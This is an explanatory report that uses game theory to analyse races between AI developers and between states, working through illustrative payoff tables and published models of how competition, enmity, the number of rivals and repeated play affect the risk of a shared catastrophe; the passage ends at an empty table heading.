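# Game theory and the avoidance of technological catastrophe: models of dangerous races and why they cannot secure safety alone

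## The game theory needed to follow the argument

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Economists use it to analyse auctions, prices and bargaining, and strategists have used it to analyse arms races since the early Cold War. In recent years, researchers have used it to study whether rivals building powerful artificial intelligence (AI) will take enough care to avoid a catastrophe that they would all share.

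Their answers conflict. Some conclude that competition pushes each developer into risks that none wants. Others hold that a common danger gives everyone a reason for restraint, which means developing more slowly or more carefully than one could. Much of the dispute is about which of three small games resembles the real situation: the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt or Chicken. Kluth's Bloomberg Opinion column *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* uses all three to describe today's AI rivals. The same rivalry can fit any of these games, depending on a few numbers.

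### Where the approach came from

The mathematician John von Neumann published an article on parlour games in 1928. In 1944, he and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave game theory its first general form in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes that their framework at first covered only special cases. The best known was the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, as in chess. Von Neumann also advised the US government on nuclear weapons. According to Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war*, he was certain that war with the Soviet Union would come, and in 1950 he reportedly argued for bombing it at once.

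Chess is a poor model of conflict between two nuclear powers, because both powers can lose. Thomas Schelling, an economist, made this point central to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The Nobel Prize (2018) background paper on his 2005 award credits him with shifting attention from zero-sum games to the mixture of conflicting and common interests found in almost every decision that involves several people. The idea was less obvious then than it looks now. In a later preface to the book, Schelling (1980) recalls a scholar of nuclear strategy who had always thought conflict and common interest were separable, and who learned from the book that they could be parts of one structure.

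Around 1980 Glenn Loury and other economists added the idea of a race by modelling firms that compete for a patent. A firm that spends more on research has a higher chance per month of making the discovery. The first to make it takes the patent, and the rest get nothing. A firm that loses such a race loses only its own money, but the models in this report add a danger to everybody.

### Two rivals and one technology

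In a simple example, two developers, Ash and Birch, are building a technology that will bring wealth and power to whoever has it first. It could also cause a disaster if they build it carelessly. Ash and Birch are the *players*. Each has two *strategies*. It can hold back or race, which means going faster by taking less care. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own.

A *payoff* is a number representing how much a player values an outcome, all things considered. If Ash's directors care about the lives of strangers, the payoff already includes that concern, so game theory does not require players to be selfish. It does require them to be *rational*, which means only that they can rank outcomes, work out which actions lead to them, and choose the action with the highest payoff for them given what the others do.

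The numbers below are illustrative and follow the model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025). Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most or all human cognitive work. For each of two developers, reaching AGI first is worth 10, and having the rival reach it first, safely, is worth 2. The difference, 8, is the *winner's advantage*. If both race or neither does, each has an even chance of being first, so each expects 6. If only one races, it has a three-in-four chance of being first, so it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, and the other expects 4.

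Suppose now that racing can cause a *shared catastrophe*, a disaster that harms both developers whichever of them caused it. It would take 20 from each. The chance of it is 5 percent if either or both race, and zero if both hold back. Five percent of 20 is 1, so both developers' expected payoffs drop by 1 whenever at least one of them races. In each cell, Ash's payoff comes first.

**Table 1. Prisoner's Dilemma**

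| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Ash races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If Birch holds back, Ash gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If Birch races, Ash gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is therefore Ash's *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the other does, and the same holds for Birch. So both race, and each gets 5 and faces a 5 percent chance of disaster, although each would have gotten 6 with no disaster if both had held back.

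A *Nash equilibrium*, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. We can find it by checking each cell. In the top left, either player can raise its payoff from 6 to 7 by racing. In the top right, Ash can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing, and Birch can do the same in the bottom left. The bottom right is the only equilibrium, because a player who changes its choice alone there does worse. An equilibrium is stable, but it need not be good for any player. The AI Safety Book's *Game Theory*, a textbook chapter, uses this to explain why AI races might persist even when all parties agree that they are dangerous.

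The table also shows an *externality*, a harm or benefit that a player's choice brings to others and that the player does not count. Suppose both players are holding back and Ash switches to racing. Ash gains 1 overall and Birch loses 3. Because Birch is now less likely to be first, 2 of that loss goes to Ash as a gain. The other 1 is Birch's share of the danger, and nobody gains from it. A disaster would also hurt people outside the game, but the table leaves out their losses unless Ash or Birch happens to care about them.

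The game's name comes from a story about two prisoners. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent than if both confessed. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation. Mathematicians there were applying scientific methods to military strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997).

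### A larger danger changes the game

Leave everything else alone and raise the chance of disaster from 5 to 15 percent whenever anyone races. The expected loss is now 3.

**Table 2. Stag Hunt**

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash holds back** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Ash races** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the rival holds back, a player now does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 6 rather than 5. If the rival races, the player still does better by racing, with a payoff of 3 rather than 1. Neither strategy is dominant, and there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. The game is called the stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a smaller animal alone.

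Mutual restraint is possible here, and both players like it best, but it depends on trust. If Ash thinks Birch will hold back with probability *p*, Ash's expected payoff is 6*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from holding back and 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. A player who thinks its rival is equally likely to do either will therefore race, because racing has an expected payoff of 4 and holding back has 3.5. Game theorists call racing the risk-dominant equilibrium in this case, and players can end up there even though both prefer mutual restraint.

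Abraham and colleagues give the general condition that separates a Prisoner's Dilemma from a Stag Hunt. Let A be the payoff for arriving first, B the payoff for arriving second, *x* a careful developer's chance of beating a racing one, and *c* the expected loss from disaster. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) is greater than *c*, and a Stag Hunt if it is smaller. In the story, the left side is 0.25 × 8 = 2, which equals the expected loss when the chance of disaster is 10 percent. Both developers race if the chance is lower than that, while restraint can hold if it is higher.

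This result assumes, as Abraham and colleagues state, that both sides estimate the danger alike. Suppose Ash puts the danger at 15 percent and Birch puts it at 5 percent. Racing is then dominant for Birch. If Ash knows this, its best reply is also to race, since by its own estimate racing gives it 3 and holding back gives it 1, so one confident developer is enough to restore the outcome of Table 1.

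The game becomes Chicken if the danger depends on how many are racing. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent with one racer and 20 percent with two, the expected losses are 1 and 4.

**Table 3. Chicken**

| | Birch holds back | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Ash races** | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

Only the bottom right cell differs from Table 1, but this changes the equilibria. A player now does better to hold back if its rival races (a payoff of 3 rather than 2) and to race if its rival holds back (7 rather than 6). In each of the two stable outcomes, one player races and the other gives way, as with two drivers heading for each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Either player could be the one that races, and a lone racer still leaves a 5 percent chance of disaster. Each player has a reason to look as though it will never give way, a tactic familiar from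 nuclear deterrence. In a third equilibrium, each player races with probability one-half, so both race a quarter of the time and the overall chance of disaster is 7.5 percent.

### The security dilemma

In all three tables, a player may race because it wants the prize or because it fears that the other will take it. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, focused on the fear to explain why even states that are content with what they have arm against each other. He argued that many of the measures that make one state safer make others less safe. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever the British intended.

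Jervis found this reasoning in a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum recommended building. Jervis points out that its author never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, which is the top left cell of the table.

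He then asked which changes in the payoffs make cooperation more likely, and put most weight on how badly a player does when it alone cooperates. In Table 2, if the payoff for holding back alone rises from 1 to 2, perhaps because a developer that falls behind can catch up more easily, the trust each player needs drops from two-thirds to one-half. Making a mutual race more harmful is less reliable because, as Jervis observed, once that becomes the worst outcome for both sides, the game turns into Chicken, and each can try to frighten the other into giving way.

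The security dilemma does not describe every rival. Jervis thought that British leaders in the 1930s mistook Hitler, an aggressor, for a man with limited grievances, partly because of their views on how the First World War had begun. Reassurance works on a player that is afraid, but an aggressor can exploit it.

### What repeated play adds

The tables give each rival one choice, but real developers choose repeatedly and can respond to what they see. In 1950, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in a row. The pair did not settle into constant defection. Commenting on a draft report of the experiment, Nash said the result did not count against defecting in a single play. He also described a plan for a game with no fixed end, in which a player cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever. If both players follow this plan, now known as *grim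 trigger*, they can be in equilibrium.

In the standard theory, players collect payoffs in every round. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would arrive only once and end the game, so in their model the rivals choose again each round until it arrives. Suppose the technology has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any year, the final payoffs are those in Table 1, and anything the rivals earn before then is ignored. If both hold back throughout, each expects 6. If Ash secretly races this year, it has a 10 percent chance of getting the technology while it is ahead, for a payoff of 7. Otherwise Birch finds out and both race from then on, which gives Ash 5. Ash's expected payoff from cheating is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.2, which is less than 6, so it does better to keep its word.

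Three conditions hold this up, and one can break each of them in turn.

Restraint lasts only if the future matters enough to the players. If the technology has a 70 percent chance of arriving this year, cheating yields an expected 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 5 = 6.4, more than the 6 from restraint. The break-even point in this example is 50 percent, so restraint that was stable for years can fail when the technology is close. A known end date removes restraint from the start. In the last round no later punishment is possible, so both players race. Since both will race then whatever happens, nothing restrains them in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

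The others also have to be able to notice cheating. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, says that cooperation depends partly on the ability to tell it from defection. In the example, with a 10 percent yearly chance of arrival, restraint survives if Birch takes up to six years to find out that Ash is racing. At 20 percent, the limit is three years. Jervis recommended inspection for this reason. He also recommended breaking one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side sees early whether the other is complying and loses little if it is not.

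Finally, the response has to hurt the cheater. If Birch's reaction left Ash with 5.9 instead of the 5 in Table 1, cheating would yield slightly more than 6 even at a 10 percent chance of arrival, and the threat would not deter Ash.

Even when all these conditions hold, repetition only makes cooperation possible. It is still an equilibrium for both players to race in every round, and there are many other equilibria between constant racing and full cooperation. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem. As Jervis saw, endless repetition makes a Prisoner's Dilemma resemble a Stag Hunt, in which each side will cooperate if it expects the other to. There is also no single best way to play. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments in the early 1980s, and both were won by Tit for Tat, a program that cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move. The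 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Tit for Tat came fourteenth out of fifty in the re-run most like the originals, some twenty years later.

### What rivals choose, and whether it is safe

The tables treat disaster as a one-time risk. Many dangers last for years, and modeling them requires a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that it has not occurred yet. The physicist David Gross, quoted in Scientific American, puts the risk of nuclear war at about 2 percent a year and concludes that humanity has a half-life of around 35 years. If the rate stays constant, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 35 years is indeed roughly one-half (0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.49), but the conclusion about humanity also assumes that such a war would end the species.

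An equilibrium describes what the rivals will choose, given their incentives. Whether that choice is safe is a separate question throughout this report, because the hazard rate depends on the technology and how people handle it.

Game theory bears directly on the first question, though philosophers dispute how well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* distinguishes whether it is rational to choose as the theory prescribes from whether people actually do. The second question, whether the outcome would be safe, lies largely outside the theory, as a small change to the story shows. Suppose that even careful development carries a 10 percent chance of disaster, and that racing adds to this as before. This lowers every payoff in every table by an expected loss of 2. In Table 2, mutual restraint drops from 6 to 4 and mutual racing from 3 to 1. But each player's comparison between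 its two choices is unchanged, and so is every equilibrium. Ash and Birch could achieve complete restraint, as the Stag Hunt allows, and still run a 10 percent risk of the catastrophe they were trying to avoid.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and assume danger where there is none. Abraham and colleagues assume that speed adds to the risk, and accept that strategies may change if it does not. Two developers racing towards a harmless technology would waste some money but endanger nobody. Game theory takes the percentages as given, so they have to come from knowledge of the technology itself.

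## The view that competition drives rivals to take too much risk

In Table 1, Ash and Birch both race, although each would do better if both held back. On the most pessimistic view of competition, rivals who build a dangerous technology will normally reach this outcome, even if none of them is reckless.

The argument rests on the externality in that table, in which a developer keeps what it wins by going faster but bears only part of the danger it adds. Suppose that skipping a month of tests adds one percentage point to the chance of a disaster. The disaster would do 1,000 units of harm in total, of which the developer would count 20, including whatever its directors feel for other people. Skipping the tests therefore adds 10 units of expected harm, of which the developer counts 0.2. It will skip them for any advantage worth more than 0.2, even if its directors have estimated the danger perfectly.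 Competition provides such an advantage. It also weakens the case for acting on conscience, because a careful developer's tests protect nobody if a careless rival gets there first.

Governments make similar trades. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recall that President Eisenhower authorized American commanders in Europe to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded. He wanted them to be able to stop an invasion even if they lost contact with him, though he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could then start an unintended nuclear war.

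### How much safety a race leaves

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman turned this argument into a small model in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, because no other team's AI comes into use.

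A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore the gap between winning and losing to a rival, divided by the gap between winning and disaster. A worse disaster would lower *e* in this model and make the teams more careful, whereas in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) the size of the catastrophe cancels out of the decision about when to deploy.

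The model's last parameter, μ, sets how much capability matters. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ. When μ is large, teams differ widely in capability, so a team can seldom change the result by cutting precautions. When μ is small, the teams are close in capability, and the one that takes the most risk will probably win.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, when it chooses its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organizations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

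Suppose all the teams have chosen the same *s*, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. One of them considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

The cut changes who wins only if the team would otherwise have finished behind its best rival by less than ε. Because the team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, the chance of this is ε/μ, however many rivals there are. In that case, the cut raises the team's expected payoff from *s*(1 − *e*), which it gets when a rival wins, to *s*, which it gets when it wins itself. The difference is *se*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/μ.

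There is also a downside. With probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and the probability that its AI causes a disaster is now higher by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which means *se*/μ = 1/*n*, or

*s* = μ/(*en*).

This applies when μ is less than *en*, and the chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*). When μ is at least *en*, even a small cut from complete safety would harm a team at least as much as it helped, so every team stays at *s* = 1 and the chance of disaster is zero.

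Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 start from complete safety. A team that cuts safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 from a better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from the added risk of disaster, so both teams cut. The gain shrinks as they do, because winning is worth less when the AI is more likely to cause a disaster. At *s* = 0.5, the gain and loss from another cut of 0.01 are both 0.005, so the teams stop there, with a 50 percent chance of disaster.

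**Table 4. Chance of disaster when no team knows any capability**

| Teams (*n*) | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of capability (μ) | Safety (*s*) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 60% |

Going from two teams to five raises the danger of disaster from 50 to 80 percent, even though a team gains the same amount by cutting a corner. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and each team now expects to win one time in five instead of one in two. Each team therefore gives less weight to the danger of its own carelessness, because another team will probably build the AI.

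Halving the enmity between two teams halves the gain from cutting safety. The first cut of 0.01 then brings a gain of 0.005 and a loss of 0.005, so neither team makes it, and the danger disappears. Doubling μ has the same effect, because a cut is then half as likely to change the winner.

When all the teams neglect safety, none gains an advantage over the others. With two hostile teams, each wins half the time whether both are careful or both are careless, but the race gives each an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 under complete safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers of AI, describes the same pattern among companies, which invest less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay much the same.

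The percentages are not forecasts, because Armstrong and colleagues do not estimate μ or *e* for any real technology. Some of their assumptions are optimistic. For example, their teams can achieve complete safety by going slower, which real developers may be unable to do at any speed. Other assumptions may be too pessimistic, such as that teams choose their precautions only once, when a real team might become more careful as its work began to look dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability, or everyone's, and find both cases more dangerous than this one.

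### Firms that race for something not worth having

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays AGI.

In their model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so the industry moves faster and spends less on safety. The risk of doom goes up, even counting only the cases in which a firm reaches AGI. Breaking up a large firm, which might lower prices in an ordinary market, would therefore make this market more dangerous.

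Their other main result is that when the number of firms exceeds a critical number, the firms race to AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for the firm that does it. Below that number, the expected value is positive.

Ash and Birch can illustrate why in a much simpler setting than the paper's. Their payoffs are the same as before (10 for arriving first, 2 for arriving second, a loss of 20 in a disaster), but in this example AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing the disaster, whoever builds it, and a world without AGI is worth 0 to both. The expected loss from disaster is 12, so even the winner expects −2. If Ash were alone, it would stop. But if Birch is going to build AGI regardless, Ash expects −10 if Birch finishes first and −2 if Ash does, so Ash keeps going. Birch reasons the same way, though either would stop if it were sure that the other would.

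Dziuda gives the same explanation in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A catastrophe would affect a firm even if it had left the market, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of disaster while spending billions to move faster. They also have a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every developer would let each firm spend more on safety without falling behind. A firm that could convincingly commit to a slower pace would help too, because in the model its competitors respond by slowing down.

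The critical number also determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed, but more dangerous if the number is above it. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with only a few developers.

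Other models differ on how the number of rivals affects risk. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studies players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger arises when a second player joins, and each further player makes the others less reckless. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms decide when to stop advancing, and find that firms that can see when their rivals stop never stop earlier than a monopolist would. These models give good grounds for thinking that one developer would be more careful than two, but whether five would be worse than two depends on how the danger works.

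### Leaders, laggards and the price of safety

The rivals so far have been equals, at least in what they expect of themselves. In Stafford and colleagues' model, one can be ahead. Two states compete for a technology that would give the winner a lasting military or political advantage. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge, with some chance of moving up each period. It can deploy the technology now or wait until it understands more. Deploying the most powerful version it can build makes it more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A less powerful version is safer because the state understands it better. At the third level, a state can deploy without risk.

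The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives both −1. Enmity again lies between 0 and 1, so losing is bad but a disaster is worse.

Even a little enmity can make waiting unattractive. Suppose the two states are tied at the second level. If both wait for the safe technology, each has an even chance of getting it first and an expected payoff of −*e*/2. If one instead deploys a modest version, it has a 49 percent chance of winning at once and a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise the race continues as before. Compared with waiting, its expected gain is 0.49 × *e*/2, and its expected loss is 0.01 × (1 − *e*/2). The gain is larger whenever *e* is above 0.04, so two states that would share a disaster equally will give up a risk-free technology if losing the race is more than 4 percent as bad as a disaster.

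Stafford and colleagues find that closing the gap between rival states can raise or lower the danger, depending on how the laggard behaves. If enmity is moderate, or if the laggard's technology is too weak to give it much of a chance, the laggard waits. The danger then rises when it catches up, because both states start deploying. But if enmity is high and the laggard might still win with inferior technology, it deploys at the limit of what it understands. Catching up would let it get the same performance from a version it understood better, so the danger falls when the gap closes. A desperate laggard can also make the leader less careful, since the leader has a reason to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

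They also examine the trade-off between performance and safety, and find that making the most powerful version of a technology safer can raise the total risk, because states become willing to use it. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, the states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 percent, both can hold off while one is behind, and deploy only the safer version if that state catches up. An improvement that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 percent would therefore increase the total risk. Once the states are using the most powerful version at every stage, further improvements reduce the total risk, because they can no longer lead the states to deploy it more often.

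Stafford and colleagues draw these conclusions from the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, so the danger from real rivals could be greater. They also warn against reading the results as general advice to help a laggard or hold it back. Their most consistent finding is that enmity never lowers the risk and often raises it.

Rivals can race even when they endanger only themselves. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: impatience, the danger a firm imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. In a version of Stafford and colleagues' model where a disaster harms only the state that caused it, the contest alone still leads both states to take risks they would avoid without a rival.

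### Whether the market punishes carelessness

All these models assume that safety slows a developer down. One objection is that customers do not want dangerous products. A company whose AI gives false answers or leaks private data will lose business, so building a safe product may be the fastest way to win a market.

For many kinds of accident, competition does encourage safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which examines whether insurers could discipline AI companies, points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on product quality. A system that does what its users want is both safer and easier to sell, so firms facing strong competition should invest in building one. The strength of this incentive depends on the business. CNAS (2026), a think tank on US national security, notes that the ways AI companies try to make money may lead their customers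 to demand more safety or less.

But a firm can expect to lose money on an unsafe launch and still have a reason to launch early. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms that can release an AI product now or after testing it. The first to launch gets a lasting advantage, because its users supply data that improve the product and later find it costly to switch.

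As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is unsafe for both firms and an 80 percent chance that it is safe for both. A year of testing would reveal which. A firm that launches now earns nothing this year and loses 5 in damages and reputation if the product is unsafe, so its expected loss this year is 1. If the technology is safe, the market will be worth 10 next year. The firms split it equally if they launch at the same time, but if one launches a year early, it gets 8 and the other gets 2.

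**Table 5. Two firms deciding when to launch**

| | Second firm tests first | Second firm launches now |
|---|---|---|
| **First firm tests first** | 4, 4 | 1.6, 5.4 |
| **First firm launches now** | 5.4, 1.6 | 3, 3 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though both firms know the market punishes unsafe products. Launching now has an expected cost of 1 and an expected gain of 2.4, because it brings an extra 3 next year if the product is safe. Both firms would wait only if the penalty for an unsafe launch were more than 12, which is more than the whole market is worth.

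The objection applies again when the danger is greater. With the penalty still at 5, neither firm would launch early if the technology had more than a 37.5 percent chance of being unsafe. Choi and colleagues also find in their fuller model that a high enough risk keeps both competing firms from launching early. At somewhat lower risks, firms may even be too cautious to maximize their joint profits, because each waits for the other to try the technology on the public.

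That kind of discipline works best if people can recognize a failure, trace it to the firm and withdraw the product before it does more harm. Choi and colleagues assume that firms can withdraw an unsafe technology after one period. Customers cannot switch to another firm after a catastrophe that destroys the market, and no firm can pay more in damages than it owns. Some harms also barely reduce sales. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of recommendation algorithms, which spread widely in a competitive market even though, on its account, they damage their users and social cohesion.

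*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly predicts that competition will reduce many ordinary accidents, but argues that the leading AI companies neglect research into rare, catastrophic ones. Its evidence includes a growing number of stories about companies rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. These stories fit the view that competition is to blame, but they do not show how much testing the same companies would have done without rivals.

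## The view that shared danger makes restraint rational

Firms may hold back an ordinary product if it is likely enough to fail, because each would bear part of the loss. Several authors extend this reasoning to the largest dangers. If losing control of a powerful AI would be worse for a developer than losing the race, the developer has a selfish reason to hold back, and the race need not be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

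In Table 2, for example, a 15 percent chance of disaster turned Ash and Birch's Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. How large the danger must be to have this effect depends partly on whether mutual restraint would stop the technology or only slow it down.

### If nobody has to build it

In Tables 1 to 3, one of the two developers always ends up with AGI. Suppose instead that each can decline to build it. If both decline, the world stays as it is, which each values at 0. Each values building AGI first and safely at 1, the other doing so at −1, and a disaster at −9. If both build, each is equally likely to be first. The chance of disaster is 20 percent, whoever builds it.

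**Table 6. Stag Hunt when both can decline to build**

| | Birch holds back | Birch builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Ash holds back** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **Ash builds** | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

If Birch holds back, Ash expects 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 from building, so it holds back too. If Birch builds, Ash prefers to build as well, because the disaster is equally likely either way and building gives Ash a chance of winning. If the chance of disaster were 5 percent, building alone would be worth 0.5, and the game would again be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

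More generally, let W be the value of winning, D the loss from disaster, both measured from the present state of the world, and *p* the chance of disaster. A developer whose rival holds back does better to hold back too if *p*D is greater than (1 − *p*)W, which means

*p* > W/(W + D).

If disaster is 9 times as bad as victory is good, the break-even chance of disaster is 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the break-even chance is 1 percent. Someone who thinks this race is a Prisoner's Dilemma must therefore believe either that the danger is very small or that victory would be almost as good as disaster would be bad. The second belief is not absurd, since a leader who expects a safe AI to cure aging might set a very high value on getting it soon.

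Making defeat worse cannot turn the Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, although people who defend racing often stress how terrible it would be to lose. The payoff from losing does not appear in the condition above, because nobody loses if nobody builds. It does affect how much the developers must trust each other. In Table 6, Ash should hold back if it thinks Birch is more than 44 percent likely to do the same. If a rival's victory were worth −5 instead of −1, the threshold would rise to 71 percent, which would make restraint more fragile.

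### What developers earn in the meantime

Abraham and colleagues assume the opposite, that exactly one of two countries is certain to develop AGI. Their condition for stable restraint, that the expected loss *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(A − B), therefore includes B, the payoff for coming second. The lower B is, the larger the expected loss must be for restraint to be stable.

The earlier example of repeated play ignored whatever the rivals earn before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues include these earnings, which could come from selling less advanced AI. In one version, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it until the end. Let *a* be the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, and *m* the extra income per year that a country gets by holding back rather than racing, when its rival holds back. Mutual restraint is then stable if

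[(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) − *c*] × *a*/(1 − *a*) < *m*.

With the numbers from Table 1, the part in square brackets is 2 − 1 = 1. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, restraint is stable as long as it gives a country at least 0.12 a year more than racing would. If the chance is 50 percent, the difference would have to be more than 1 a year.

Income can also work against restraint. In Table 2, the part in brackets is −1, so restraint is stable if racing and restraint earn the same until AGI arrives. But if racing earns 0.12 a year more, and AGI again has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, restraint is no longer stable. The danger is just as great, but the extra income starts immediately and the danger is some years away.

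Threats of retaliation face the same difficulty. In Table 1, which assumed no income before AGI, Ash's expected payoff was 5.2 from cheating and 6 from keeping its word. Suppose racing earns a developer 0.1 a year more than restraint, whether or not its rival races. Over the wait for AGI, this adds an expected 0.9 to the payoff from cheating, raising it to 6.1, so Ash does better by cheating even after the punishment. Abraham and colleagues show that when AGI is distant, grim trigger can sustain restraint only if mutual restraint pays more each year than mutual racing.

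Nobody knows whether faster development helps or hurts real developers overall. It may attract customers and investors, but it is expensive. Abraham and colleagues note that hasty work could also cause small accidents and a public backlash that slows the developer down. They also accept that coming second might have advantages, such as learning from the leader's work.

### Four regions in a contest between states

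The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a moratorium on artificial superintelligence (ASI) would serve a state's own interests. It defines ASI as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every economically relevant field. In its model, two states each choose to pause or to race. The model assumes that the winner's ASI is completely safe if the winner paused, and has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the winner raced.

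The model has four variables. The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in areas such as computing power and research. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so the loser gets nothing when W = 1. The harm from losing control, C, falls on both states and can be much greater than 1. Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how reliably the more capable state wins. If the states both race or both pause, the leader's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one-half when the gap is zero. Racing against a rival that pauses improves a state's chances as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would.

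Suppose two equal states are competing, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If the rival pauses, a state that also pauses has an even chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 82 percent, with an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). Pausing is better if C is above about 1.6, meaning that catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it.

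If its rival races, a state that pauses lowers its chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 percent, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9.

These two numbers separate three of the regions that Roussel and colleagues describe. In Preemption, where C is below 1.6, both states race. In Trust, where C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a Stag Hunt, and mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In Safe Harmony, where C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

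The fourth region, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. Suppose Δ is 0.2, so the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway and has much to lose from a catastrophe. The laggard races, because that raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Above 3.6, the laggard pauses as well. With C at that level, two equal states could still be stuck in a mutual race. A clear lead therefore makes restraint easier to secure in this model, because the leader will pause whether or not it trusts the laggard.

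The borders move with the other variables. Table 7 applies the model's formulas to two equal states.

**Table 7. Cost of lost control (C) at which the game changes**

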